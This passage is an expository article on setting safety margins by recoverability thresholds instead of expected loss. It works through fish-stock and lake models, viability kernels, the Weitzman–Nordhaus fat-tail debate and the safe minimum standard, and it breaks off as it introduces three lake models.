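# Safety margins defined by recoverability thresholds rather than expected loss

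## What it means for a state to be recoverable

A safety margin is the distance people keep between a system's present condition and a condition they want to avoid. There are two common ways to decide how large it should be. One is to estimate the average harm a choice would cause and keep it low. The other is to find the point past which nobody could bring the system back to an acceptable condition, and keep the system well away from it.

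Four bodies of work have tried to define precisely when a system can no longer recover. Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how a changing system can stay within limits. Control barrier functions come from control engineering, where designers need a rule that makes a machine brake before a collision becomes unavoidable. The safe operating space comes from Earth-system science and sets limits on pressures such as atmospheric carbon. Resilience engineering grew out of the study of accidents. People now apply these ideas to AI because AI systems increasingly act on their own, and because developers have little history to help them estimate how likely the worst outcomes are. It can be easier to judge whether someone could still notice a failure, stop it and repair the damage.

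### The basic terms

A fish stock makes a convenient example. Above 20 units, the stock regrows. Below 20 it dies out, even if nobody catches another fish. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect: when fish are too sparse, each one contributes less to the next generation, and growth turns negative. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, gives an equation equivalent to

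$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \frac{r\,X\,(K - X)(X - A)}{K A} - Y$$

Here X is the size of the stock, K is the largest stock the waters can support, A is the critical size, r sets the pace of growth and Y is the catch. If A is 20, K is 100 and r is 0.1 per year, then without fishing a stock of 60 grows by 4.8 units a year and a stock of 30 by about 1, while a stock of 10 shrinks by about half a unit.

Some real fish stocks may have a critical size below which they do not recover. Canada closed its commercial fishery for northern cod in July 1992, and the stock failed to rebound even though catches had fallen. According to *Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019), models with a critical size fit that failure better than models without one. This evidence is indirect because researchers infer the critical size from the stock's failure to recover.

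The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment and affect its future. One number is enough for the example. For a real fishery, De Lara (2018), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, suggests the number of fish at each age. A *control* is an action that the people responsible for the system can take to change its course, such as reducing fishing. A *disturbance* is a change that those people did not choose, such as an El Niño event that disrupts breeding. The *acceptable set* contains the states that people consider good enough to live with, whether or not those states can last. If the local port needs a stock of at least 50 units to make a living, the acceptable set is every stock of 50 units or more.

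A state is *recoverable* if the available controls can return the system to the acceptable set, and keep it there, within a stated time and cost. The *recoverability threshold* is the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, and the *minimum recoverable state* is the worst recoverable state. If the port can stop fishing immediately and wait indefinitely for the stock to recover, the threshold is 20 units. The *safety margin* is the distance from the present state to the threshold, so a stock of 60 has a margin of 40. If the worst anticipated shock would kill 30 units, it would leave a stock of 30 and a margin of 10.

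*Expected loss* is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If a shock that removes 30 units of fish has a 10% chance of striking this year, the expected loss is 3 units, whether the stock starts at 60 or at 45. But from 45 the shock leaves 15 units, and the stock dies out. A more careful calculation would also count the future fish lost when the stock dies out. Supporters of the two approaches mainly disagree about whether that correction is enough.

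### Six things to state

Calling a stock of 30 units "recoverable" means little without more detail. In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues asked of resilience in general, "of what to what?" *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) expands the question to cover the state, the objective, the disturbances, the cost, the available controls and the time scale. A claim that a state is recoverable needs similar detail: recoverable to what, by whose action, after which disturbances, within what time, at what cost, and judged over what period.

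The observer chooses what the system should return to, as Tamberg, Heitzig and Donges (2020) stress in *A modeler's guide to studying the resilience of social-technical-environmental systems*. They point out that different observers may want timber, biodiversity or beauty from the same forest. They also describe an aquarium in which the oxygen drops to zero and later returns to normal. An observer who cares only about oxygen can call this a recovery, but one who cares about the fish cannot, and has to add a level below which the oxygen must never fall.

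The threshold of 20 also depends on somebody being able to close the fishery. Suppose instead that boats outside anyone's control take 2 units a year. The 30 units left after the shock produce only about 1 new unit a year, so the stock shrinks. The threshold is now about 37 units, the size at which growth just replaces the catch, so the stock is about 7 units below the threshold instead of 10 above it.

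Repeated disturbances can have a similar effect. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) models a faster-growing stock with the same critical size, 20 kilotonnes, and the same capacity, 100. When boats take 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock settles into a cycle between roughly 73 and 85. As long as that harvest continues, any stock below 54 collapses, so a manager who measured the distance to 20 would badly overestimate the margin. The timing of the harvest also matters. Taking 40 kilotonnes every ten months removes fish at the same average rate, 48 kilotonnes a year, but destroys the stock.

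The threshold also depends on how soon the system must recover. With no fishing at all, the stock in the first example needs about nine and a half years to grow from 30 units to 50, and about 35 years to get there from 21. If the port can survive only five years without fishing, the threshold is about 36 units, and a stock of 30 is too small. Tamberg and colleagues mention a fish stock that recovers 50 years after a collapse, which is too late to help someone who has invested in the fishery.

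For cost, Bien, Schultz and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience basins of complex systems*, offer an explicit test. They work mainly with power grids, but the test applies to anything with a measurable performance S and a lowest acceptable level S\*. The shortfall ΔS is the amount by which S lies below S\*, or zero if it does not. A function W converts the shortfall into a cost per unit of time, and the total over the whole recovery must stay below a limit L:

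$$\int W(\Delta S(t))\,dt < L$$

If cost means missing fish, the climb from 30 units to 50 adds up to about 115 unit-years, so it would not count as a recovery under a limit of 100. People may well disagree about what to count as a cost. Martin's example is a model of a lake that phosphorus from farms can turn from clear to murky. In one version the farmers refuse any loss, and the cost is the time the lake spends murky. In another they tolerate temporary losses, which Martin adds to the cost. Some lakes might clear in time only if the farmers gave up their profits for a few years, so whether such a lake is recoverable depends on whether they agree to do so.

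A definition of recoverability must also specify how long the recovery has to hold. If each year brings a 1% chance of a shock large enough to push the stock past the threshold, the chance of crossing it is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. To account for this kind of uncertainty, *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant) uses a probability of resilience, which is the highest probability that any strategy can achieve of reaching a robust state before a given date. A state is robust if a system starting from it will very likely keep the desired property for a long time.

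Fisheries managers already state some of these things. *Criteria for defining multi-annual plans as precautionary* explains that ICES, which advises governments on fishing in the North Atlantic, judges a management plan by the probability that the spawning stock is below a set limit. Canada also sets a deadline. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advice on Guidance for Limit Reference Points* (2023) describes legal requirements, dating from 2019, to keep stocks above a limit that marks serious harm, and to carry out rebuilding plans within prescribed periods for stocks that fall below it.

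In the fish example, only the threshold of 20 comes from biology alone. The others also depend on what people want, what they are able to do and how long they can wait. So two analysts who agree on the biology can still set different thresholds.

### Acceptable states and recoverable states

A state can be acceptable without being recoverable. Suppose the stock is at 55 units, which is enough for the port, but the fleet holds licences that nobody can revoke to catch 10 units a year for the next five years. By the equation above, the stock will be down to about 15 units when the licences expire, and closing the fishery then will not save the stock.

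Martin found states of this kind in the lake model. The water is clear and the farms are profitable, but so much phosphorus flows in that the lake will turn murky even if the farmers cut the inflow as fast as they can. These states lie outside the viability kernel, which is the set of acceptable states from which some choice of controls keeps the system acceptable for the whole period. Some of them still count as recoverable because the lake clears again before the deadline. Martin assigns an infinite cost to the states from which it never clears.

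A state can also be recoverable without being acceptable. A stock of 30 units is too small for the port, but if the fishery closes for ten years, the stock will grow back to 50.

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) name these combinations in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*. Their example is a river where ducklings can stay in a nest without effort but cannot swim back up waterfalls. The "dark upstream" is the undesirable water from which a duckling can still reach the nest. From a "trench" it can never reach desirable water again. In an "abyss" it can do so only a limited number of times, and part of the abyss lies in desirable water. Checking only whether the present state is acceptable does not distinguish that part of the abyss from the nest. That requires knowing how the system moves and which controls are available.

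Recovery is also different from resistance. Bien and colleagues use "robust" for a system that limits its decline and "resilient" for one that recovers afterwards. A fish stock that loses only a few fish in a storm but never replaces them is robust but has not recovered.

### Irreversible and irrecoverable changes

A change is irreversible if the system cannot return to its earlier state. A state is irrecoverable if no available control can lead from it to a lasting acceptable future on the stated terms. Suppose the shock that reduces the stock to 30 units also wipes out one of its separate spawning groups. The survivors can grow back to 80 units, but that group is gone. The change is irreversible, but the state is still recoverable unless the port counted the lost group as part of what it wanted back. Kittel and colleagues use the term "backwaters" for a related case, in which a system can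 remain in desirable states as long as someone keeps managing it but can no longer reach the states that are safe without management.

A state can also be irrecoverable even when the decline is reversible. A stock of 21 units will eventually return to 50 if the fishery closes, but too late for a port that can wait only five years.

Environmental scientists often use "reversible" and "irreversible" without defining them. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 articles in which one or both concepts played a substantial part, and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition. Some authors used "irreversible" to mean an absolute end, such as extinction, while others meant only that a return would take too long on some time scale.

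The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has changed its definition of irreversibility. In the glossary of its fifth assessment report, a state is irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the system took to reach that state. In the sixth, the recovery time is instead compared with "the time scale of interest". Both definitions cover only natural recovery, so a state can be irreversible in the IPCC's sense but recoverable with human intervention.

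Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, describes murky lakes that would not clear even if the inflow of phosphorus fell to zero. Their murkiness is irreversible in that sense, but dredging the phosphorus out of the lake bed can still clear them. Buhr and colleagues add that "irreversible" sometimes means only that a change is too expensive to reverse, in which case a larger budget would make it reversible.

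## The case for a recoverability limit instead of expected loss

People who favour a recoverability limit usually argue that some losses end all later gains, that small chances of such a loss add up when people keep taking them, and that nobody knows well how likely or how large the most extreme losses are. They conclude that whoever decides should first exclude the choices that could lead to an unrecoverable state, and then pick the best of the rest. Many critics accept parts of this argument but reply that a careful calculation of expected loss already accounts for them.

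### Losses that end all later gains

A port loses a few years of catches when a storm kills some of a healthy fish stock, but it loses all future catches if the storm pushes the stock below its critical size. The size of that second loss depends on how much of the future people count.

Two well-known definitions of disaster for all humanity rest on this difference. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as threats that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. A disaster that killed half the world's people would fall outside his definition if the survivors could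 rebuild.

Few losses are that final. A port that loses its cod may turn to shrimp or tourism. Even a permanent loss can have a finite size. If a fishery would have earned 8 units of money a year for a century, losing it today costs 800, and an analyst can use that figure in an ordinary expected-loss calculation.

### Small chances that add up

A 1% yearly chance of losing the stock, which adds up to 63% over a century, can still look worth taking. Suppose the port can choose between two fishing policies. The risky one earns 10 a year but carries a 1% chance each year of destroying the stock, after which the port earns nothing. The safe one earns 8 a year with no such risk. If the port collects each year's earnings only when the stock survives that year, the risky policy's expected total over n years is

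$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} 10 \times 0.99^{t} = 990\,(1 - 0.99^{n})$$

| Years | Chance of ruin under the risky policy | Expected total, risky policy | Total, safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 180 | 160 |
| 45 | 36% | 360 | 360 |
| 100 | 63% | 628 | 800 |
| 200 | 87% | 857 | 1,600 |

The risky policy has the higher expected total for the first 45 years and the lower one after that. Its total never exceeds 990, while the safe policy's keeps growing. An analyst who adds up expected earnings over a century will therefore choose the safe policy without any rule about thresholds. The calculation goes wrong only if the analyst stops too early, for example by comparing only next year's expected earnings, which are 9.9 for the risky policy and 8 for the safe one.

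That is a large concession to the critics, but it depends on how the analyst treats the distant future. Economists usually discount later gains. At 5% a year, the risky policy is worth 165 and the safe one 160, even if both run forever. Below about 4.2%, the safe policy is worth more. Whether the port accepts a 63% chance of losing its fishery within a century therefore depends on a difference of less than one percentage point in the discount rate. Some people will take that as a reason to decide the survival of the fishery separately.

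The risk also has to persist for the argument to hold. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and halves every year, because people learn or build defences, the total chance never exceeds 2%. The risky policy is then better over any horizon. Anyone who multiplies a small yearly risk over a century assumes that nobody will reduce it.

The physicist Ole Peters makes a more radical objection to expected values in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). He argues that economists assume processes are ergodic when they are not. A process is ergodic if the average over time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at one moment. Suppose a coin toss raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Averaged over a large crowd of gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single gambler who keeps playing sees about as many heads as tails, and each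 pair multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the crowd's expected wealth is about 130 times its starting value, while a gambler with 50 heads and 50 tails has half a percent left. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou describe a gamble with the same two rates, measured in utility. They conclude that the positive expected value misleads the individual, who has no access to the crowd's winnings, and propose that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth instead.

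This resembles the argument about ruin, since a society also lives through only one history. But economists have pointed out that expected utility theory can handle the coin toss, because it assumes people maximise expected utility, which need not rise in proportion to wealth. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. Maximising the growth rate means putting a share (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Maximising expected utility gives (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The two agree when γ is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, so for this problem the growth-rate rule is a special case of expected utility. If the risky asset has an expected return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, and the safe one returns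 2%, an investor following the growth-rate rule puts all the money into the risky asset, while an expected-utility investor with a γ of 2 puts in half.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, add that expected utility theory applies to one-off choices, so it needs no assumption about averages over time. They also give a case in which maximising growth leads to an absurd choice. Someone starts with $10,000 and chooses between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides the money by 1,000 each round, which is certain to leave almost nothing. Process B multiplies the money by 10 each round with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. B has a more than 99.9% chance of ending at $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's tiny chance of near-total loss outweighs everything else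 in the average of the logarithms. A rule that treats ruin as bad enough can recommend certain poverty to avoid a very small chance of something only slightly worse.

### Keeping the chance to learn

Economists have another way to account for irreversibility within expected value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness when its future value is uncertain. If people are likely to learn more, preserving it for now has an extra value, because they can still develop it later but could not undo development. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, and it exists even if no one is averse to risk.

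Suppose a town can drain a marsh and gain 60. The marsh is equally likely to be worth 100, if fish breed there, or nothing. The expected value of keeping it forever is 50, so a simple comparison favours draining. But suppose a survey will settle the question within a year, and draining a year late gains 56. If the town waits, it keeps the marsh if it is worth 100 and drains it otherwise, which gives an expected value of 78. Waiting without learning anything would give an expected value of at most 56, so the survey adds 22, which is the quasi-option value. The net benefit of waiting for the survey, compared with draining today, is 18. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that this net benefit is the option value used in investment theory, and that it differs from the quasi-option value because only the net benefit accounts for what people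 give up by waiting.

As the OECD notes, cost-benefit analysis can include quasi-option value if people can gather new information. This partly supports a limit, because counting the value of learning makes people more reluctant to make a final choice. But it doesn't set a fixed boundary. If the survey would provide no new information, or if draining the marsh gained 200, the town should drain it today. Protection can be irreversible too. A town that spends its savings on a sea wall cannot get them back if the sea does not rise, and the OECD mentions investments like this that have only one use.

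### Losses that nobody can estimate well

All these calculations need probabilities. The analyst in the port example knew that the yearly risk was 1%. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that we cannot know the probabilities of the worst outcomes, and that expected utility can then fail to give a usable answer. He called this result the dismal theorem.

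It concerns how much a society should give up today to have a little more in the future. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and y its natural logarithm. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little, and Weitzman uses the common assumption that its value is C^(−η), which equals e^(−ηy). The number η measures aversion to risk. The expected value today of one extra unit in the future is then

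$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

where β is a discount for time and f(y) is the probability density of y. Very bad futures are those in which y is a large negative number.

If y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the integral is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t has "fat" tails, meaning its probabilities shrink much more slowly towards the extremes, in proportion to a power of y. The value of an extra unit grows exponentially as y falls, which eventually outweighs any power-law decline in probability, so the integral is infinite. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number of them makes the integral finite.

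Taken literally, this means that a society should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by setting a floor under consumption, below which a society dies. He ties the floor to the amount that people would pay to reduce the chance of their own destruction. Economists infer a value of roughly 100 times yearly consumption per person from how people treat risks to their own lives. With that value and η = 2, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If the value is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor drops to 0.1%. The amount to give up today is now finite, but it depends heavily on a value for the survival of civilisation that nobody knows how to set.

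William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs strong assumptions. His draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) uses a simpler model in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a small k means a fat tail. With risk aversion α, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as α is less than 1 + k, so a fat tail alone is not enough for the theorem to apply. To estimate k, he looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found a k of 4.2 for declines of more than about 15%, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. If k is 3, which he takes as representative, α would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, and economists normally find less risk aversion than that.

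These figures weaken the claim that the theorem describes climate change, but they are less reassuring about events with no precedent. Every country in the sample collapsed in a world where other countries still functioned and could trade with it or send aid. The estimate for the largest declines is also imprecise and comes from overlapping periods. Weitzman argued that a limited record is weak evidence about outcomes far outside it, and this record includes no worldwide collapse.

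Nordhaus also questions how the theorem applies to decisions. Suppose someone could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. With no floor on Weitzman's utility function, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. Yet societies accept very small risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinous. Nordhaus also notes that the theorem contains no policies. If no policy can change the worst outcomes, they count equally under every policy and drop out of the comparison. An unbounded expected loss therefore does not by itself favour any action.

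Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer in their views than the theorem's name suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) agreed that extreme events need careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

This debate provides the best support for a recoverability limit. When extreme, unlikely outcomes largely determine the expected loss, analysts have to choose how bad the worst outcome is before they can calculate it, and setting a threshold is one way to make that choice openly. But people who set a threshold have to know roughly where it lies, and biologists could only infer a critical size for the northern cod population after it collapsed. Replacing expected loss with a limit helps only where people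 can locate the threshold better than they can estimate the probability of crossing it.

### Excluding first and optimising afterwards

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a rule of this kind, the safe minimum standard, in *Resource Conservation*, first published in 1952. *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* (Seidl and Tisdell, 2000) explains that under this rule, a community should keep a renewable resource, such as a species or a groundwater basin, out of a "critical zone". In this zone, the resource is so depleted that people can no longer reverse the decline at a reasonable cost. The community uses economic calculation only to find the cheapest way to meet the standard.

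Ciriacy-Wantrup chose this order because he thought that people often cannot assign a probability to an irreversible loss, and that keeping the standard usually costs little compared with such a loss. He thought that whether a loss is irreversible depends on technology, on what people want and on their institutions, much as the recoverability of a fish stock depends on who can close the fishery. He also preferred to express the standard through practices or conditions instead of a single quantity. For a river, he suggested keeping enough dissolved oxygen for fish to live, which avoided the need to put a price on clean water.

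The economists Perrings and Pearce, as reported by Seidl and Tisdell, offer a further argument. If the damage from an activity jumps at a threshold, someone who maximises net benefit will expand the activity until it is very close to that threshold, because each step before it still adds net benefit. If the threshold is slightly nearer than expected, the result is ruin. A better calculation would include uncertainty about the threshold's location and lead them to stop earlier, but it would require a probability for each possible location. Perrings and Pearce conclude that the size of the margin is an ethical judgement, and that markets can allocate resources within it.

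The assumption of low cost causes the most trouble. In 1978 the economist Richard Bishop restated the rule so that people should adopt the standard unless its social costs are "unacceptably large". Without this exception, a community would have to protect every species at any price. But the exception requires someone to judge when protection costs too much, and several later writers concluded that cost-benefit analysis should decide. Seidl and Tisdell object that this undoes the original idea, and that society should decide which costs are unacceptable. They also cite the German economist Ulrich Hampicke, who asked for whom the costs would be unacceptable. He argued that in many developing countries a fairer distribution of wealth would make conservation affordable. Seidl and Tisdell doubt that the costs are still as low as they were in the 1950s.

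Attempts to derive the standard from game theory have been inconclusive. Bishop and Richard Ready treated the choice as a game against nature, in which a cautious player picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Two equally plausible versions of the game gave opposite answers, one for protecting the species and one for developing its habitat. Palmini later got both versions to agree by minimising regret, the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. But calculating regret still requires putting a value on the loss of the species.

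### When a large penalty does the work of a limit

Control engineers have shown that under some conditions a limit and a penalty lead to the same choices, so the dispute disappears. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller, which is a rule that picks a control for each state of a machine. The controller earns rewards over time, and later rewards count for less. Some states are failures, such as a robot lying broken on the floor. An engineer can forbid every course that leads to failure, or can subtract a penalty p when a failure happens and let the controller maximise the total. Many engineers use the penalty but guess at its size.

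Massiani and colleagues prove that there is always a finite penalty p\* above which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever that is possible, and does as well at its task as any safe controller could. Inside the viability kernel, where failure is still avoidable, a safe controller never incurs the penalty, so raising it doesn't lower the controller's return. Outside the kernel failure is certain, so raising the penalty lowers the return from every state there, until no reward can make up for leaving the kernel.

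In one of their examples a robot stands on a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest. If it drives off the near edge it gains 1 point per unit of time as it falls, and then it breaks. The smallest sufficient penalty is

$$p^{*} = \tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau} - \tau$$

where L is the length of the shelf, v the robot's speed, T_f the duration of the fall and τ the time scale over which the controller discounts. With L = 1, v = 0.2 and τ = 1, a fall that lasts 1 unit of time needs a penalty of about 4.4. A fall that lasts 5 needs about 295. When a failure takes a long time to arrive, a short-sighted controller hardly notices it, and the penalty has to be enormous to make up for that.

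The port's choice has a similar structure. Over 20 years the risky policy earns about 20 more than the safe one, with an 18% chance of ruin. Any extra penalty on ruin above about 111 makes the safe policy rank higher. Because the safe policy has no risk of ruin, even a penalty of a million would do no harm.

The proof depends on conditions that do not always hold. The system has to be deterministic, so that the same control in the same state always has the same result. Once the system leaves the kernel, it must fail within some maximum time. The engineers have to know which states count as failures, and the controller has to be exactly optimal. In practice, engineers approximate the optimal controller, often with neural networks, and it is an open question whether a finite penalty still suffices then. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to systems with disturbances if some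 set of states stays safe under any disturbance. If no such set exists, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task.

### When no choice is free of risk

Outside engineering, perfectly safe choices are rare. Even a closed fishery can lose its stock to disease. A strict limit that excludes every act with any chance of ruin therefore excludes almost every option, including doing nothing. Treating ruin as an infinite loss does not help, because a 1% chance of ruin and a 50% chance then have the same infinite expected loss, which leaves no way to rank them.

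Bostrom offers a rule of thumb that avoids this deadlock: maximise the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. It can always rank two options with different risks, but following it strictly can mean giving up a lot for a small reduction in risk. Suppose one policy earns 8 a year with a yearly chance of ruin of 1 in 10,000, and another earns 1 a year with a chance of 0.9 in 10,000. Someone who only minimises the chance of ruin must choose the second, and so must someone who sets the penalty for ruin at a million. They give up seven eighths of the earnings to reduce the yearly chance of ruin by 1 in 100,000. So when every option carries some risk, the size of the penalty still matters, and choosing it means deciding how much safety is worth.

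A common compromise is to cap the probability of ruin and optimise below the cap. The ICES test for fishing plans has this form, and so do some proposed risk thresholds for AI. But a cap still depends on the probabilities that were supposed to be unknown. It does require less judgment than a full expected-loss calculation, because an analyst has to decide only whether the probability is above or below one number and does not have to assign a value to the loss.

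Whoever sets a cap on the chance of ruin must also say what period and whose decisions it covers. If the cap is 1% per decision, a hundred independent decisions at the cap carry a 63% chance of ruin. To keep the risk over a century to 1%, the yearly risk has to stay near 1 in 10,000. If ten companies or countries can each cause the same catastrophe, their combined risk has to stay within that yearly limit.

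Penalties cannot reliably enforce a cap either. Massiani and colleagues give a small example with two actions. One is safe and earns nothing, and the other earns 1 but leads to failure. Their cap lets the controller choose the second action at most 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the controller always chooses the second action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, failing every time scores the same as failing 10% of the time. The limit and the penalty are therefore no longer equivalent when the cap is above zero.

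Listing the shocks that the system must survive avoids stating a probability, but it still relies on a rougher judgement of probability. For example, the port could keep its stock high enough to withstand a loss of 30 units, however likely that loss is. Whoever chose 30 rather than 60 presumably did so because a loss of 60 seemed too unlikely to plan for.

A limit used alone can also permit severe harm. Suppose a policy earns 10 a year and never endangers the stock, but each year carries a 5% chance of an accident that costs 100. The policy satisfies the limit, even though its average result is 5 a year, well below the safe policy's 8. If people optimise among the choices that satisfy the limit, as Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed, they will reject this policy because of its expected loss.

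Cases are harder when the two stages conflict. A society may be able to recover from a war or a pandemic even though the deaths are irreversible. If avoiding ruin always comes first, preventing such deaths, however many, can never justify even a slight increase in the chance of ruin. Most people would want an exception here, like Bishop's for excessive cost, and would then have to say how much loss is too much.

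## Viability theory

A rule that excludes unrecoverable states is useful only if someone can identify those states. Viability theory offers a way to calculate them from a model of how a system changes and how people can steer it.

### The viability kernel and the capture basin

Let x be the state of a system, u the control that people apply, and U the set of controls available to them. The model gives the rate at which the state changes:

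$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,u), \qquad u \in U$$

If K is the acceptable set and T is the period considered, the viability kernel is

$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K : \text{some choice of controls keeps } x(t) \in K \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T\}$$

A state belongs to the viability kernel if at least one course of action keeps the system acceptable for the whole period considered, even if all others fail. That period can be infinite, as in the definition Kittel and colleagues use.

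The capture basin of a target set C contains the states from which people can steer the system into C:

$$\text{Capt}(C) = \{x_0 : \text{some choice of controls gives } x(s) \in C \text{ at some finite time } s\}$$

Kittel and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the system must stay inside a given set on the way. This version suits the aquarium, where the oxygen must never fall low enough to kill the fish.

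A system that reaches the acceptable set may leave it again, so recovery means reaching the viability kernel. The recoverable states are therefore the kernel's capture basin, Capt(Viab(K)), minus any states from which the return takes too long or costs too much. In the fish example, if the port can close the fishery at any time, the kernel is the whole acceptable set, and its capture basin is every stock above 20. The boats that nobody controls leave the kernel unchanged but shrink the basin to stocks above about 37.

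Some authors use "viability kernel" for this larger set, although in Aubin's classical sense the kernel contains only acceptable states. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026), which applies the theory to human ageing, includes in the kernel states of poor health from which treatment could restore acceptable function and then maintain it. Defined this way, the kernel grows when new treatments become available and shrinks when treatments are lost.

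### Finding the kernel by deletion

In 1994 the mathematician Patrick Saint-Pierre published an algorithm that finds the kernel on a grid of states. It starts with all the acceptable states and repeatedly deletes those that have no safe next move.

A toy example from Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, shows how this works. A spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity gets stronger as it descends. At each step the pilot can let the ship fall or fire the thrusters at low or high power. State 1 is the highest position and state 5 is a crash. The following moves fit their description:

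| Present state | Next state if it falls | Next state with low thrust | Next state with high thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The algorithm starts with states 1 to 4, in which the ship has not crashed. On the first pass it deletes state 4, because every move from there ends in a crash. It keeps state 3, because high thrust holds the ship in place. The second pass deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops, and the kernel is states 1, 2 and 3. Someone who checked only for crashes would call state 4 safe, because the ship is still intact, but it will crash whatever the pilot does.

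Now suppose high thrust stops working. The first pass again deletes state 4. State 3 survives that pass because low thrust leads to state 4, which was still on the list when the pass began. On the second pass, both remaining moves from state 3 lead off the list, so the algorithm deletes it too. The third pass deletes nothing, and the kernel has shrunk to states 1 and 2. Each pass finds the doomed states one step further from the crash.

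A similar procedure finds a capture basin by starting with the target and repeatedly adding every state that has a move into the current set. With both thrust levels working, the capture basin of state 1 contains only states 1 and 2. From state 3 the ship can hover forever, but it can never climb again.

Real systems rarely move exactly from one grid point to another, so a program has to let each point represent the states around it. On a finite grid, the algorithm always stops after a finite number of passes, and *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains that the result approaches the true kernel as the grid becomes finer. But on any particular grid, standard methods can label unsafe states as safe, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). The paper proposes a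 method whose only errors are to label safe states as unsafe, however coarse the grid.

### Why more variables cost so much

The computation required by grid methods rises exponentially with the number of variables (*A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, 2013), a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. If a program divides each variable into 100 values, a system with one variable has 100 grid points, a system with two has 10,000, one with six has a trillion, and one with ten has 10²⁰. On each pass, the program may have to check every control at every remaining point.

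This limit matters even for modest problems. A fishery model that tracks the number of fish at each of ten ages has ten variables. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, call the general case intractable. They report that faster algorithms that work only for particular classes of systems can generally approximate the kernel for six to ten variables. Engineers can also split some systems into parts if the parts affect each other in simple enough ways. Splitting six variables into two groups of three reduces the grid from a trillion points to about two million.

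Another problem is that no finite grid can cover variables without an upper limit, such as economic output. Kittel and colleagues replace each such variable x with x/(x_mid + x), which lies between 0 and 1. The grid is then finest, relative to the size of x, around the chosen value x_mid.

### Martin's lake

Martin applied the theory to a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Her model needs only two variables, so it is possible to see exactly where the kernel ends. The amount of phosphorus in the water, P, changes according to

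$$\frac{dP}{dt} = L - bP + r\,\frac{P^q}{m^q + P^q}$$

L is the inflow of phosphorus from farms, and b is the proportion of phosphorus that the water loses per unit of time. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake bed releases back into the water. The release has a maximum rate of r and reaches half that rate when P equals m, while q sets how abruptly it rises. Martin uses r = 1, m = 1 and q = 8, so the release rises very abruptly, from about 0.004 when P is 0.5 to 0.5 when P is 1.

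She compares three lakes that differ only in b:

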